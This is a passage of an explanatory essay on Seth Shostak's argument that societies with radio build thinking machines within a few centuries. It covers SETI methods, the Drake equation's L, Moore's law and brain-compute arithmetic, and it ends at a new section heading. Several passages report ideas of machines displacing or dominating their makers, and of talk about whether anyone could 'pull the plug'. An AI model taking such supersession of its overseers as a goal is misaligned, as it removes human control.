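# Seth Shostak's argument that societies with radio soon build thinking machines

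## What does Shostak claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

In August 2010 the American astronomer Seth Shostak told BBC News that a society invents thinking machines "within a few hundred years of inventing radio". He added "at least if we're any example", and expected humans to build them this century. Marketplace, an American business programme, reprinted the remark with his conclusion that such a society has invented its own successors and stays a biological intelligence for only a few hundred years. If so, any aliens that astronomers ever hear are probably machines.

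The wording varies slightly between sources. Popular Science (2010) gave the human case as "a couple hundred years". In the journal paper behind the interview, Shostak wrote "at most only a few hundred years", which makes the figure a fairly loose upper limit. *Looking for E.T.?*, a 2010 Space.com article, quotes the paper at some length.

Shostak works on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which is mainly a search for artificial radio or laser signals from other stars. He took his doctorate at Caltech in 1972 and has been at the SETI Institute, a research organisation in Mountain View, California, since 1991. Before that he worked in conventional radio astronomy. SETI Institute's *Seth Shostak*, his staff page, lists about two decades of papers on hydrogen gas in galaxies, along with a 1985 search for signals from the centre of the Milky Way, and then more than 400 popular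 articles. In 2026 Big Picture Science's *Seth’s Bio*, on the site of the radio show he co-hosts, still lists him as senior astronomer at the Institute. He is not an AI researcher. In *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, a talk at Caltech, Shostak (2009) said that humans would invent their own successors and credited the prediction to "the artificial-intelligence community".

Shostak was not the first to suggest that aliens might be machines. Steven Dick's *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* lists MacGowan and Ordway in 1966, Davies in 1995 and Shostak himself in 1998 as having raised the subject. Shostak's 2010 remark adds a time limit, which is that a society will build thinking machines within a few centuries, at most, of inventing radio.

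### Where to point the telescope

Shostak's argument matters for how SETI observers use telescope time. Those who pick their targets one by one mostly pick stars that might have habitable planets, with liquid water on the surface and a light atmosphere. That is a sensible way to look for biology. But if biological intelligence soon gives way to machines, Shostak (2009) writes in the abstract of the conference version of *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, such searches "may be chasing a very short-lived prey". Machines need energy and raw material, but have no obvious need for water.

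So Shostak suggested also looking near hot stars, black holes and neutron stars, where energy and matter are plentiful, and at Bok globules, small dark clouds of dust and gas only about ten degrees above absolute zero. Machinery runs more efficiently when it can release its waste heat somewhere cold. Gizmodo quotes him as proposing "at least a few percent of our time" for places that sentient machines might like. That is a small share, but it matters in a field with so few people. In *Using Radio in the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, his 2014 written testimony to the US Congress, Shostak counted roughly a dozen scientists and engineers working full time on SETI in the whole country.

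### What a radio search can find

A radio search points an antenna at a star, splits the incoming static into millions of very narrow frequency channels, and looks for a channel with more power than noise alone would produce. Narrowness distinguishes a transmitter's signal, which can put all its power into a channel one hertz wide, from natural emission. Natural sources such as quasars and pulsars spread their energy over a broad range of frequencies, as Backus explains in *What sort of patterns do scientists working on the Search for Extraterrestrial*. The narrowest natural emission line that UCLA SETI's *Is it really ET?* mentions is 550 hertz wide, more than fifty times as wide as the signals its astronomers seek.

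The system Shostak described at Caltech used channels about 1.4 hertz wide. Software recorded the power in each channel once a second for four or five minutes, then searched the data for signals that pulsed slowly or drifted in frequency. Drift matters because a transmitter whose signal doesn't drift must be turning with the Earth, either on the ground or in geosynchronous orbit. A typical observation left a dozen or so candidates, and the observers could usually tell within ten minutes whether a signal was terrestrial. They were looking for evidence that someone was transmitting rather than for a message such as the digits of pi, and a channel that narrow carries almost no information.

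This equipment detects transmitters, not minds, so for SETI's purposes Shostak defines an intelligent species as one that can build a radio transmitter, whatever its literature is like. (Some searches look for laser flashes, but a laser is a transmitter too.) He starts his timeline with radio rather than language or farming because SETI receivers can't detect a society before it has radio, however intelligent it is.

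We can detect a society's radio signals only if they have had time to reach us and are strong enough. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a society that has had radio for 200 years is detectable at most 200 light-years away. UCLA SETI's *Is humanity detectable by aliens?* calls this region a detectability bubble and notes that older societies have larger ones. Television and radar signals leak into space unintentionally, but Shostak expected the leakage from Earth to shrink as fibre-optic cable replaced broadcast towers, with powerful radars perhaps the exception. A society's detection window is the period in which it gives off signals that our present instruments could detect, which may differ from the period in which it has radio.

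BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I’m very optimistic there's life out there* reported in October 2026 that there was still no sign of life beyond Earth. The lack of any sign is weak evidence, because by Shostak's count in 2014 astronomers had looked carefully, over a wide range of frequencies, at no more than a few thousand star systems out of hundreds of billions.

### The Drake equation and its last term

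How many transmitting societies might there be? The usual way to organise one's ignorance on this point dates from 1961. The astronomer Frank Drake had made the first modern radio search the year before, examining two nearby stars, and he now needed an agenda for a small conference at Green Bank, West Virginia. He wrote this:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

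*N* is the number of societies in our galaxy whose signals we might hear. *R*<sub>*</sub> is the rate at which stars form. The next five terms reduce that rate: the fraction of stars with planets, the number of planets per system that could support life, the fraction of those where life appears, the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent species that build something we could detect. *L* is how long such a society keeps transmitting.

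The first six terms of the Drake equation multiply to give the number of new transmitting societies per year. Multiplying that rate by how long each society transmits gives the number transmitting at any moment. As an illustration, if one new society appeared in the galaxy each year and each transmitted for 300 years, about 300 would be transmitting at once, or roughly one for every 700 million stars in a galaxy of 200 billion. If each transmitted for a million years, there would be one for every 200,000 stars. Shostak told Congress that, on the more conservative estimates, a search would have to cover a million star systems or more before it found anyone. A search of that size would probably fail in the first case but would have several societies within its reach in the second.

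Everything therefore depends on *L*, and nobody knows its value. Shostak (2009), in *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck*, calls it arguably the term we know least about, because it depends on sociology rather than astronomy or biology. He reports that published estimates range over five orders of magnitude, and he quotes Carl Sagan's remark that for *L* we are extrapolating from no examples. Humans are not an example because we have not stopped transmitting yet. SETI researchers generally assume that *L* is long, and they more or less have to, because otherwise, as Vakoch points out in *Encoding Our Origins*, two societies are statistically unlikely to exist close enough in time and space to make contact.

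Shostak's few hundred years is the time between a society's first radio and its first thinking machines, while *L* is the number of years the society transmits, whoever or whatever runs the transmitter. A society could build thinking machines 200 years after its first radio, hand control to them, and keep transmitting for another ten million years. Its *L* would be very long even though its biological phase was short. A society that destroyed itself 200 years after inventing radio would have a short *L* and might never have built a thinking machine. Shostak also considers that possibility in his chapter on *L*, but it has different implications for the search.

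### Moore's law, and three things people call by that name

Shostak bases much of his confidence that thinking machines will come soon on Moore's law, so it helps to know what Gordon Moore wrote.

In 1965 Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a single chip to make the cost per component as low as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest point at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason why it would not keep doing so for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He had drawn his trend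 line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

The forecast held up well. Ten years later Moore (1975), by then at Intel, analyzed the sources of the growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Since the first planar transistor of 1959, the number of components on a chip had risen about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in the design of devices and circuits. He thought this cleverness might yield at most another factor of four, and without it he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

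By "Moore's law," engineers now usually mean that two-year doubling. The physicist Carver Mead coined the name, and the Computer History Museum describes the prediction as self-fulfilling because chip makers treated it as a schedule they had to meet.

Both of Moore's forecasts concern the number of components on a chip, and by themselves they do not tell anyone how fast a computer runs or what a given amount of computing costs. Three quantities get mixed up here:

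- **Transistors per chip** is the descendant of what Moore counted.
- **Clock speed** is the number of cycles a processor steps through each second.
- **Price-performance** is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, for example operations per second per $1,000.

Shostak switches between different measures of computing progress. In the Caltech talk he showed a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec of price-performance, the computing power that a constant sum would buy over the years, and called it "Moore's Law again". A few paragraphs later he compared the clock speed of his 1977 home computer, one megahertz, with that of a laptop, more than a gigahertz. He also said that the speed of SETI searches doubles every 18 months because their electronics follow Moore's law, although neither of Moore's two papers contains an 18-month figure.

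Moore himself treated cost and component count separately. His 1975 paper gives a 65,000-fold rise in the number of components but a fall of only "several thousand-fold" in the cost of each electronic function.

Differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth because doublings compound. A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> in *t* years. At Moore's two-year rate, transistor counts double fifteen times in thirty years, growing by a factor of about 33,000. Clock speed increased about 1,000 times between Shostak's two computers, which are roughly thirty years apart, so it doubled about every three years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* finds that the computing capacity of personal computers doubled every year and a half between 1975 and 2009, a pace that gives a factor of about a million in thirty years. If the price of a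 personal computer stays more or less fixed, that last figure roughly approximates the growth in price-performance, which a forecaster needs to estimate when an ordinary buyer will be able to afford a given amount of computing. On these figures, transistor counts would understate thirty years of growth in price-performance by a factor of about thirty, and clock speed would understate it by a factor of about a thousand.

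### The machine and the interval

Shostak uses "thinking machine" to mean a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. He said explicitly that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, did not think. He also considered computing power insufficient on its own, telling the Caltech audience that a desktop computer with the power of a human brain might or might not be able to think, depending on whether "the software guys can keep up".

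Sources differ on what kind of machine would fulfill Shostak's forecasts. Live Science reports his argument in terms of "strong" artificial intelligence, and Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* equates his machines with artificial general intelligence. IFLScience quotes him on machines "able to beat humans on an IQ test". The IQ test is a much easier standard, since a program could pass one and still be very bad at most of what people do all day. Anyone who checks his forecasts against events has to say which standard they are using, because the choice can change the date on which a forecast counts as fulfilled.

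The radio-to-AI interval is the number of years between a society's first radio transmitters and its first thinking machines. On Earth it began around 1900, the date Shostak uses for the invention of radio. If he is right that thinking machines will arrive this century, the human interval will be at most 200 years, which is within the few hundred he claims. The detection window opens somewhat later, because the earliest transmitters were far too weak to be detected from another star.

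Shostak starts from a chart of computer prices and makes three inferences. First, he infers from the growth of computing power that thinking machines will follow. Second, he infers that other societies that build radios will develop as Earth has. Third, he infers from the short interval between radio and AI that if we ever receive a signal, it will most likely come from a machine.

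## How does the argument run, step by step?

Shostak usually makes the argument in a few sentences, as a story that starts with the invention of radio and ends with machines running the galaxy. The fullest version open to any reader fills about two pages of his 2009 talk at Caltech, and his other talks, papers and interviews supply steps that the talk skips. Put together, they give five premises:

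1. A society that builds radio builds computers soon afterwards.
2. The computing power that a fixed sum buys grows exponentially, and within decades it matches the power of a brain.
3. Software that can use this power to think follows.
4. Thinking machines design better machines, and those design better ones again, far faster than Darwinian evolution improves brains.
5. Other societies that build radio develop in roughly the way ours has.

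He concludes from them that the radio-to-AI interval is a few centuries at most, and that most of the intelligence in the universe is machine intelligence. Shostak tends to state these conclusions together, but either could be true without the other. If every society built thinking machines within 200 years and the machines all broke down a decade later, the interval would be short but most intelligence would still be biological. If thinking machines took 50,000 years to arrive and then lasted for a billion, they would still be the majority despite the long interval.

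### From radio to a machine that thinks

Shostak bases the premise about computers on two dates. "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers," he says in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*, and it seems to him "a hard arc to avoid". He doesn't explain there why radio would lead to computers. In Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They’ll Probably Be Robots*, he generalizes that a civilization with radio is within fifty years of computers, and then probably another fifty to a hundred years from AI. That makes the whole interval 100 to 150 years, which on Earth would mean thinking machines between 2000 and 2050. Most of his other statements allow more time.

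The premise about computing power comes from Moravec's graph of price-performance. Shostak told his Caltech audience that, on this trend, a $1,000 desktop computer would have the power of a human brain by 2020. That date depends on both the trend and an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and both are open to dispute. Abbasi's interview, *SETI’s Seth Shostak on How, When, and Where We Will Meet Aliens*, gives the same date for most home computers to match a brain in raw processing, with speeds doubling every 18 months.

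In the same interview, Shostak asked how long after the hardware someone would write the software for a machine that could take over Abbasi's job and write articles for Popular Science. His answer was maybe 10 years, or 50, or 100, or 200. He doesn't believe the people who say it will never happen. With a range that wide, the hardware date hardly affects the total, since a 20-year error in it is small if the software takes 200 years.

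Shostak gives the software premise the least support in his Caltech talk. He makes it conditional on the programmers keeping up. He says that people at AI conferences had moved on from discussing whether a machine could write the Great American Novel to whether anyone would be able to pull the plug. He also repeats a saying among AI researchers that one shouldn't confuse a lack of success with a lack of progress. These remarks describe the mood of the field in 2009. He doesn't explain what the software would have to do, or why anyone should expect it within centuries of the hardware.

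### Machines that design machines

Darwinian evolution is slow because natural selection can only keep or discard variations that arise at random. Shostak's example at Caltech was the horse, which stood knee-high to a person about 60 million years ago. Human brains have evolved faster, growing from one pound to three in three million years, but he doubts they will ever reach five, because babies' heads are already about as big as their mothers can deliver.

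Shostak calls the evolution of machines Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Lamarck was wrong about animals, but his idea fits machines quite well because an engineer can put an improvement straight into the next model. In his undated essay *Living Machines*, Shostak describes a machine that adds memory by building and inserting more circuitry. According to *ET machines sought by astronomer*, a magazine report on his 2010 journal paper, each new machine would begin with all of its predecessor's knowledge.

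Once machines do the designing, each one can design a better successor. In a 2016 talk reported by Live Science, Shostak described telling the thinking machine to design something better than itself, building what it designs, and giving the new machine the same instruction. IFLScience quotes him giving the same account in 2025. According to the journal paper, within five years of a machine that equals one human, its successor is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The Caltech talk gives twenty years for a different milestone, a desktop computer with as much computing power as the entire human species.

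What evidence does he have for this? Mainly the thousandfold rise in clock speed between his 1977 home computer and his laptop, which he said "just blows Darwin away". But human engineers produced that rise. It is good evidence that deliberate design outpaces natural selection, and no evidence at all about whether machines can take over the designing. Smithsonian magazine, reporting another of his talks, notes that some scientists think a machine can become only as smart as its designers, in which case the process would stall at the first step. That objection looks weak as a general rule, since Deep Blue played better chess than the people who programmed it. Still, Deep Blue didn't go on to design a better Deep Blue. (Shostak himself described the performance as "a very speculative talk".)

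### From Earth to everyone else

The steps so far concern only Earth. To extend the argument to aliens, Shostak has to assume that other societies resemble ours, and how much he assumes varies a good deal between texts.

Shostak states the argument most plainly in an editorial introducing a set of symposium papers. Shostak (2017), in *Introduction*, first argues that humans are engineering their own successors, then openly assumes that others do the same: "Assuming that something similar happens to other technological societies". An undated essay for the Caltech Alumni Association also makes the conclusion conditional, saying that if this technical evolution is commonplace, most intelligence is nonbiological. But the same essay says that looking for aliens on planets like ours "flies in the face of our own experience", even though the experience it cites is a forecast that humans will build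 thinking machines within two centuries of inventing radio. By March 2026, he had shortened the argument to one line. Cosmic Log (2026) quotes him guessing that the aliens will be machines "because that's what we're doing, right?"

Shostak makes a much weaker assumption in a Guardian opinion piece that Futurism reported on. He wrote that if humans can build such machines, some extraterrestrials will have done so already. This requires only some extraterrestrials to have built them, rather than most. Whether that is enough depends on which of his two routes to a universe full of machine intelligence he takes.

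The first way to make the argument is to count societies. If nearly every society that invents radio soon builds thinking machines, and if the machines last much longer than the biological phase did, then at any moment most of the societies transmitting radio signals are machine societies. The argument assumes that other societies resemble ours fairly closely.

The second way is to let the machines travel. In 2001 Shostak granted that intelligence might be very rare, arising on perhaps one in a million planets with life, or one in ten million. He thought even that might be enough if the few intelligent species invented machines, because machines can spread between the stars far more easily than living things. *Living Machines* adds that machines travelling at one per cent of the speed of light could spread throughout the galaxy in a few tens of millions of years, and that the galaxy has had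 about ten billion years for this to happen. The 2010 paper suggests a "winner take all" outcome, in which the first machines dominate the whole galaxy.

If machines spread, the interval between radio and AI can be almost any length. A society could take 100,000 years to get from its first radio to its first thinking machine, and its machines could still fill the galaxy. But this version of the argument assumes that the machines want to travel, and it raises the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why none of them seem to be here. Shostak isn't troubled by this. He told the Caltech audience that there are no bears in his backyard, but he doesn't conclude that bears don't exist.

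### With Moore's law and without it

Shostak gives two arguments that the interval between radio and thinking machines is short. In the hardware argument, he projects the growth of computing power until it matches a brain's, adds some time for developing software, and estimates a date. The timescale argument depends only on thinking machines following radio within centuries, whatever the exact date.

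At Caltech, Shostak read the date 2020 for thinking machines off Moravec's graph, then immediately said that it could be "2020—or 2050 or 2100, it doesn't matter". A little later he explained that "this is a timescale argument". By 2016 he allowed for a date as late as 2250. Counting from 1900, that is 350 years, about the longest interval that "a few hundred" can describe.

The date when thinking machines arrive doesn't matter to Shostak because he is comparing the interval between radio and thinking machines with the ages of other societies, which could be enormously older than ours. Dick cites an estimate that the median age of an extraterrestrial civilization is 1.7 billion years. On that scale, the difference between 100 and 350 years is negligible.

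The paper that prompted the BBC interview has two versions, which argue the point differently. Shostak first presented it at a congress in Daejeon, South Korea, in October 2009. The congress abstract cites "timescale arguments" and doesn't mention Moore's law. The journal *Acta Astronautica* put the paper online on 7 July 2010 (Edwards 2010, *SETI may be looking in the wrong places*). The passages quoted from it in the magazine report again cite the exponential growth of computer power, and they include a forecast that consumer computers will match a brain by 2040.

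The 2017 editorial has no growth curve either. In it, Shostak says the trajectory of our technology points to machines with general intelligence "within a century or two" of our developing radio transmitters and lasers. That date is loose because lasers came about sixty years after radio. Counting from radio gives 2000 to 2100, and from lasers 2060 to 2160. He thinks it "likely" that humans will build such machines, but "certain" that the next intelligent species on Earth will dwarf us.

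*Interview with Seth Shostak* (Siduri, 2001), published on the Pigdog website, is the earliest of these texts and makes the clearest case without a curve. In it Shostak mentions neither Moore's law nor a date. He saw no reason why a machine couldn't think unless there is something magical about a brain. He said the brain looked like a slow computer operating in salt water, a description he had heard somewhere and couldn't place. If that is all it is, he reasoned, then some algorithm does what the brain does, and whoever finds the algorithm has a thinking machine. They would use the machine to improve itself, feed it the Library of Congress and the British Museum, and before long have it running the world or some part of it. They would do this even with misgivings, because "if you don't do it, maybe the next guy does it".

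This is a better argument for the software than anything in the Caltech talk. It offers a reason to think that thinking machines are possible and a motive for societies to build them. People who believe that brains do things no computer program could will reject it at the start, but others will find the possibility of such machines hard to deny.

The 2001 case gives no reason to expect thinking machines within centuries rather than millennia. People wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone managed it, so something can be possible and badly wanted and still take a very long time. Shostak was well aware of this in 2001, when he said that AI researchers were always predicting imminent success and that it kept not arriving. Moore's law seems to supply the missing reason. Chips could stop improving tomorrow without refuting the timescale version of the argument, but without Moore's law,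 the phrase "a few hundred years" rests on little more than Shostak's judgement of how AI research is going. The forecast also becomes very hard to test, because it fits 2020 and 2250 equally well and so can't fail in the lifetime of anyone now reading it.

The conclusion that most intelligence is machine intelligence is much less sensitive to all this. If the interval between radio and thinking machines were 10,000 years, Shostak would be wrong by a factor of thirty or more, but the interval would still be less than a thousandth of one per cent of the age of a civilization 1.7 billion years old. The conclusion does require an assumption outside the five premises, that machines last a long time or spread widely once they exist.

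| Premise | Does the short interval depend on it? | Does the machine majority depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio soon leads to computers | Yes | Only loosely; a delay of thousands of years would do no harm |
| Computing power climbs exponentially to the level of a brain | Only in the hardware version | No |
| Software follows | Yes, and within centuries | Yes, but at any speed |
| Machines design better machines | No; the first thinking machine ends the interval | Yes, if machines are to displace their makers |
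| Other societies resemble ours | Yes, for any society except our own | Yes for most societies, or for a few whose machines spread |
| Machines last or spread | No | Yes |

### The engine in the horse

An obvious alternative is that the makers merge with their machines rather than being replaced by them. Siduri favoured this. She had told Shostak at an earlier event that she couldn't wait to have a chip in her brain, and she now asked why one wouldn't combine the advantages of both.

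Shostak compared adding chips to a brain to fitting a horse with a six-cylinder engine. He granted that the horse might run faster, but he saw no reason to keep it when one could have a Ferrari. By 2009 he had changed the engine to four cylinders and the car to a Maserati, and he used the same version in 2016. He argues that the biological part soon holds the rest back, so once the chips do most of the thinking, a designer who starts afresh will leave out the brain.

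His interviewers weren't convinced. Siduri pointed out that in this case the horse is building the engine. A car maker has no attachment to horses, but people care about their own heads when they decide what to put in them. Shostak answered that hybrids never last, and challenged the room to name a technology that was still a hybrid. A second interviewer called the challenge unfair, because people stop calling something a hybrid once it succeeds. Siduri then offered television, as a cross between radio and the movies. Shostak thought television was just radio, and argued that its developers hadn't come from the film industry, but he conceded that she might be right.

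Siduri's point about the horse seems the strongest of these. The image makes it plausible that a pure machine would outperform a hybrid, but it doesn't show that anyone would choose to become such a machine or make way for one. Shostak needs his remark about the next guy to get that far. If some people or societies keep their biological parts and others don't, and the two groups compete, then performance may decide the outcome regardless of what the first group wanted.

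The image also covers two different futures. In 2001 and 2009, Shostak had in mind separate machines that take over from us and perhaps keep us as pets. In the 2016 talk, as Live Science reports it, AI connects with people's bodies for a while, and then the people abandon their bodies and become fully digital. The difference matters greatly to the people concerned but hardly at all to an astronomer with a radio telescope, since a machine is transmitting either way.

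If Shostak is wrong and hybrids do last, his claim of a short interval would largely hold, because a society would still leave ordinary biology behind soon after inventing radio. The philosopher Susan Schneider has a similar idea, the "short window observation", which Gizmodo explains as the idea that a society able to transmit radio signals is probably only a short step from upgrading its own biology. Schneider told Popular Science that she expects long-lived civilizations to enhance their brains towards synthetic intelligence, so her aliens become postbiological through the hybrid stage that Shostak dismisses. Whether they would then count as machines depends on how much of their biology remains.

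### Where the ideas came from

The worry about machines overtaking people is much older than SETI. Dick, a historian of astronomy, traces it to Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that "the machines are gaining ground upon us". Two books on extraterrestrial intelligence first applied it to aliens in 1966. Joseph Shklovskii and Carl Sagan ended theirs with a chapter on artificial intelligence and galactic civilizations. They observed that very long-lived beings would find interstellar radio much more rewarding than we do, because they could wait for the replies. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway wrote that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to being dominated by them. The only way they saw to avoid this was to keep the automata distinctly less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals. Dick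 thinks that Shklovskii and Sagan's book completely overshadowed MacGowan and Ordway's, and that readers overlooked its chapter on AI because the material about biological aliens was more exciting.

Shostak took ideas as well as a graph from Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec described a "postbiological" world, predicted machines as complex as ourselves within a century, and contrasted them with slow biological evolution. Shostak drew much the same contrast at Caltech. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to have their brains scanned and willingly live on as software. Shostak's 2016 account of humans going digital is similar.

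Dick (2006) says in *The Postbiological Universe* that neither Shostak's 1998 book, *Sharing the Universe*, nor its forerunners had carried the idea to its logical conclusion. Dick proposes a reason why other societies should go the same way, which he calls the Intelligence Principle. It holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution, so societies will improve intelligence as far as they can, and any that pass up the chance put themselves in danger. The principle resembles Shostak's remark about the next guy, but Dick presents it as a general law of history.

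If the principle is true, it strongly supports the assumption that other societies resemble ours. But Dick concedes that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution even for humans, and that he can only extrapolate current trends using some general evolutionary ideas. He also allows more time than Shostak does, with up to 1,000 years for human-machine hybrids and up to a few thousand for a biological phase. Comparing a thousand years of biology with a billion years of civilization, he concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological.

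## What does Moore's law give when the calculation is done?

A comparison of a thousand years with a billion, like Dick's, can absorb almost any error. A forecast that a desktop computer will match a human brain by 2020 can't, and the sum behind it is short enough to check on the back of an envelope. Shostak doesn't set it out in his talk, but it must look something like this:

$$\text{years to brain level} = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{B}{C}\right)$$

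*B* is the number of operations per second a machine would need to do what a human brain does. *C* is the number that $1,000 buys today, and *T* is the time that number takes to double. The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to get from *C* to *B*. If *B* is eight times *C*, the wait is three doublings, or four and a half years at the 18-month pace Shostak quotes.

The $1,000 figure comes from Moravec (1998). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he doubts that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one imitation person while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Human-like machines make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, so he asks when a machine equivalent to a brain will cost about $1,000. That question is sensible for the labour market but slightly odd for SETI, because a society's first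 thinking machine ends its radio-to-AI interval whatever the machine costs. A laboratory willing to spend $1 million would have such a machine ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years, sooner.

Shrinking budgets can also cancel the gains from cheaper computing. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, recalls that AI researchers worked on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and on $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, while computing became about a thousand times cheaper. For some thirty years, a typical AI program had about one million instructions per second to work with, which Moravec rates as barely insect brainpower.

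### Three estimates of a brain

A laptop's price and speed give a good starting estimate of *C* in 2009, the year of Shostak's Caltech talk. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008) lists Apple's MacBook at $1,099 and about 10,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction is a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. So $1,000 bought roughly 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second.

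*B* is much harder to estimate. Moravec bases his value on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and he had spent decades writing robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina checks about a million small regions of the image for edges or movement about ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second. In 1998 he took the whole brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, and in 2008 to be 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing circuitry. Both times he arrived at about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the brain.

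Most of the risk of error is in the scaling step. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier attempt in which Moravec scaled up from the same retina by number of neurons rather than by size and got 10<sup>13</sup>, a tenth of his later figure. He also uses chess as a check. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he gives no independent evidence for that efficiency, so the check mostly shows that the two numbers can be made to agree.

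Kurzweil's estimate is a hundred times higher. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he estimates that a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions would need "about 10 quadrillion calculations a second", or 10<sup>16</sup>. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020 if the semiconductor industry's projections held.

The most careful of the three estimates came later and is the least precise. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and compared four methods:

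- The mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what they do.
- The functional method is Moravec's, which scales up from a part that machines can already imitate.
- The limit method works out the most computing that the brain's energy supply could pay for under the laws of physics.
- The communication method, which he discusses only briefly, starts from how much information the brain can move around.

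Carlsmith relies mainly on the first method, which gives him a plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations (sums on numbers with a movable decimal point) per second. He trusts the retina-based estimate less, both because the rest of the brain may not resemble the retina and because some newer models of retinal cells suggest that Moravec's method gives too low a figure. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and puts the chance that a machine needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 per cent. He calls these back-of-the-envelope numbers and asks readers not to rely on them heavily. The estimates also assume the right software, which he warns may be very hard to write.

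Instructions, calculations and floating-point operations aren't quite the same thing, but with estimates this rough the difference hardly matters. Starting from the 2009 laptop, the formula gives these dates:

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Multiple of the 2009 laptop | Doublings | Date at 18 months | Date at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (Carlsmith, low end) | 1,000 | 10.0 | 2024 | 2029 |
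| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec) | 10,000 | 13.3 | 2029 | 2036 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 100,000 | 16.6 | 2034 | 2042 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Kurzweil, in Forbes) | 1 million | 19.9 | 2039 | 2049 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (Carlsmith, high end) | 10 million | 23.3 | 2044 | 2056 |

The year 2020 does not appear in the table. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would have doubled just over seven times between 2009 and 2020. The laptop would then have been about 160 times faster, but still only one sixtieth as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain. To reach 10<sup>14</sup> by 2020, computing power would have had to double every ten months, and to reach Kurzweil's figure, every six or seven months.

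Shostak credits Moravec's graph for his date of 2020, and he most likely used an old version of it. In 1998 Moravec believed that the doubling time had fallen from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months by the late 1990s, and he saw hints that it was still falling. A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of the speed needed. Closing that gap would take twenty doublings, which at one a year would have ended in about 2017. Moravec predicted suitable machines for the 2020s.

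But the twelve-month pace didn't last. Between that computer and the 2008 MacBook, speeds rose about a hundredfold in eleven years, a doubling every 20 months. The machines also got cheaper, so price-performance improved somewhat faster. In 2008 Moravec expected the remaining gap to take another "20 or 30 years" to close, which means 2028 to 2038. Kurzweil kept the earlier date, and Scientific American (2008) printed his forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020. Shostak's 2009 date therefore matched Kurzweil's and was about a decade earlier than Moravec's at the time. A year later Shostak gave 2040, which fits the arithmetic much better because Kurzweil's estimate yields almost exactly that date at 18 months per doubling.

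### What a mistake costs

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of ten thousand, but this matters little for Shostak's argument. A tenfold error in *B* adds or removes log<sub>2</sub> 10 = 3.32 doublings, which moves the date by 5 years with an 18-month doubling time and by 6.6 years with a two-year doubling time. The full spread moves it by 20 or 27 years. Even if a brain needs 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, and Carlsmith thinks a machine is unlikely to need more than that, computers would reach that speed by 2082 with a two-year doubling time.

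If computing power doubles every two years, the brain estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, to add 200 years. No neuroscientist will find an error that large. Critics who object that nobody knows how much computing a brain does are right, but their objection does little to weaken Shostak's conclusion of "a few hundred years".

Errors in *T* are worse because they multiply the whole wait rather than adding to it. Closing Kurzweil's millionfold gap takes 30 years with a doubling time of 18 months and 60 years with a doubling time of three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, surveyed earlier estimates, and the slowest had a doubling time of 4.4 years, which puts the date at about 2097. With a doubling time of ten years, the wait would end around 2208, some three centuries after the first radios, which still just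 about counts as a few hundred years.

The formula doesn't work if growth stops. If *C* levels off below *B*, the wait is infinite, at least for a buyer with $1,000. The hardware version of the argument therefore depends much less on neuroscience than on whether chip makers keep finding improvements. Shostak told his Caltech audience that the 18-month trend would continue "for at least another couple of decades".

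### From one brain to the whole species

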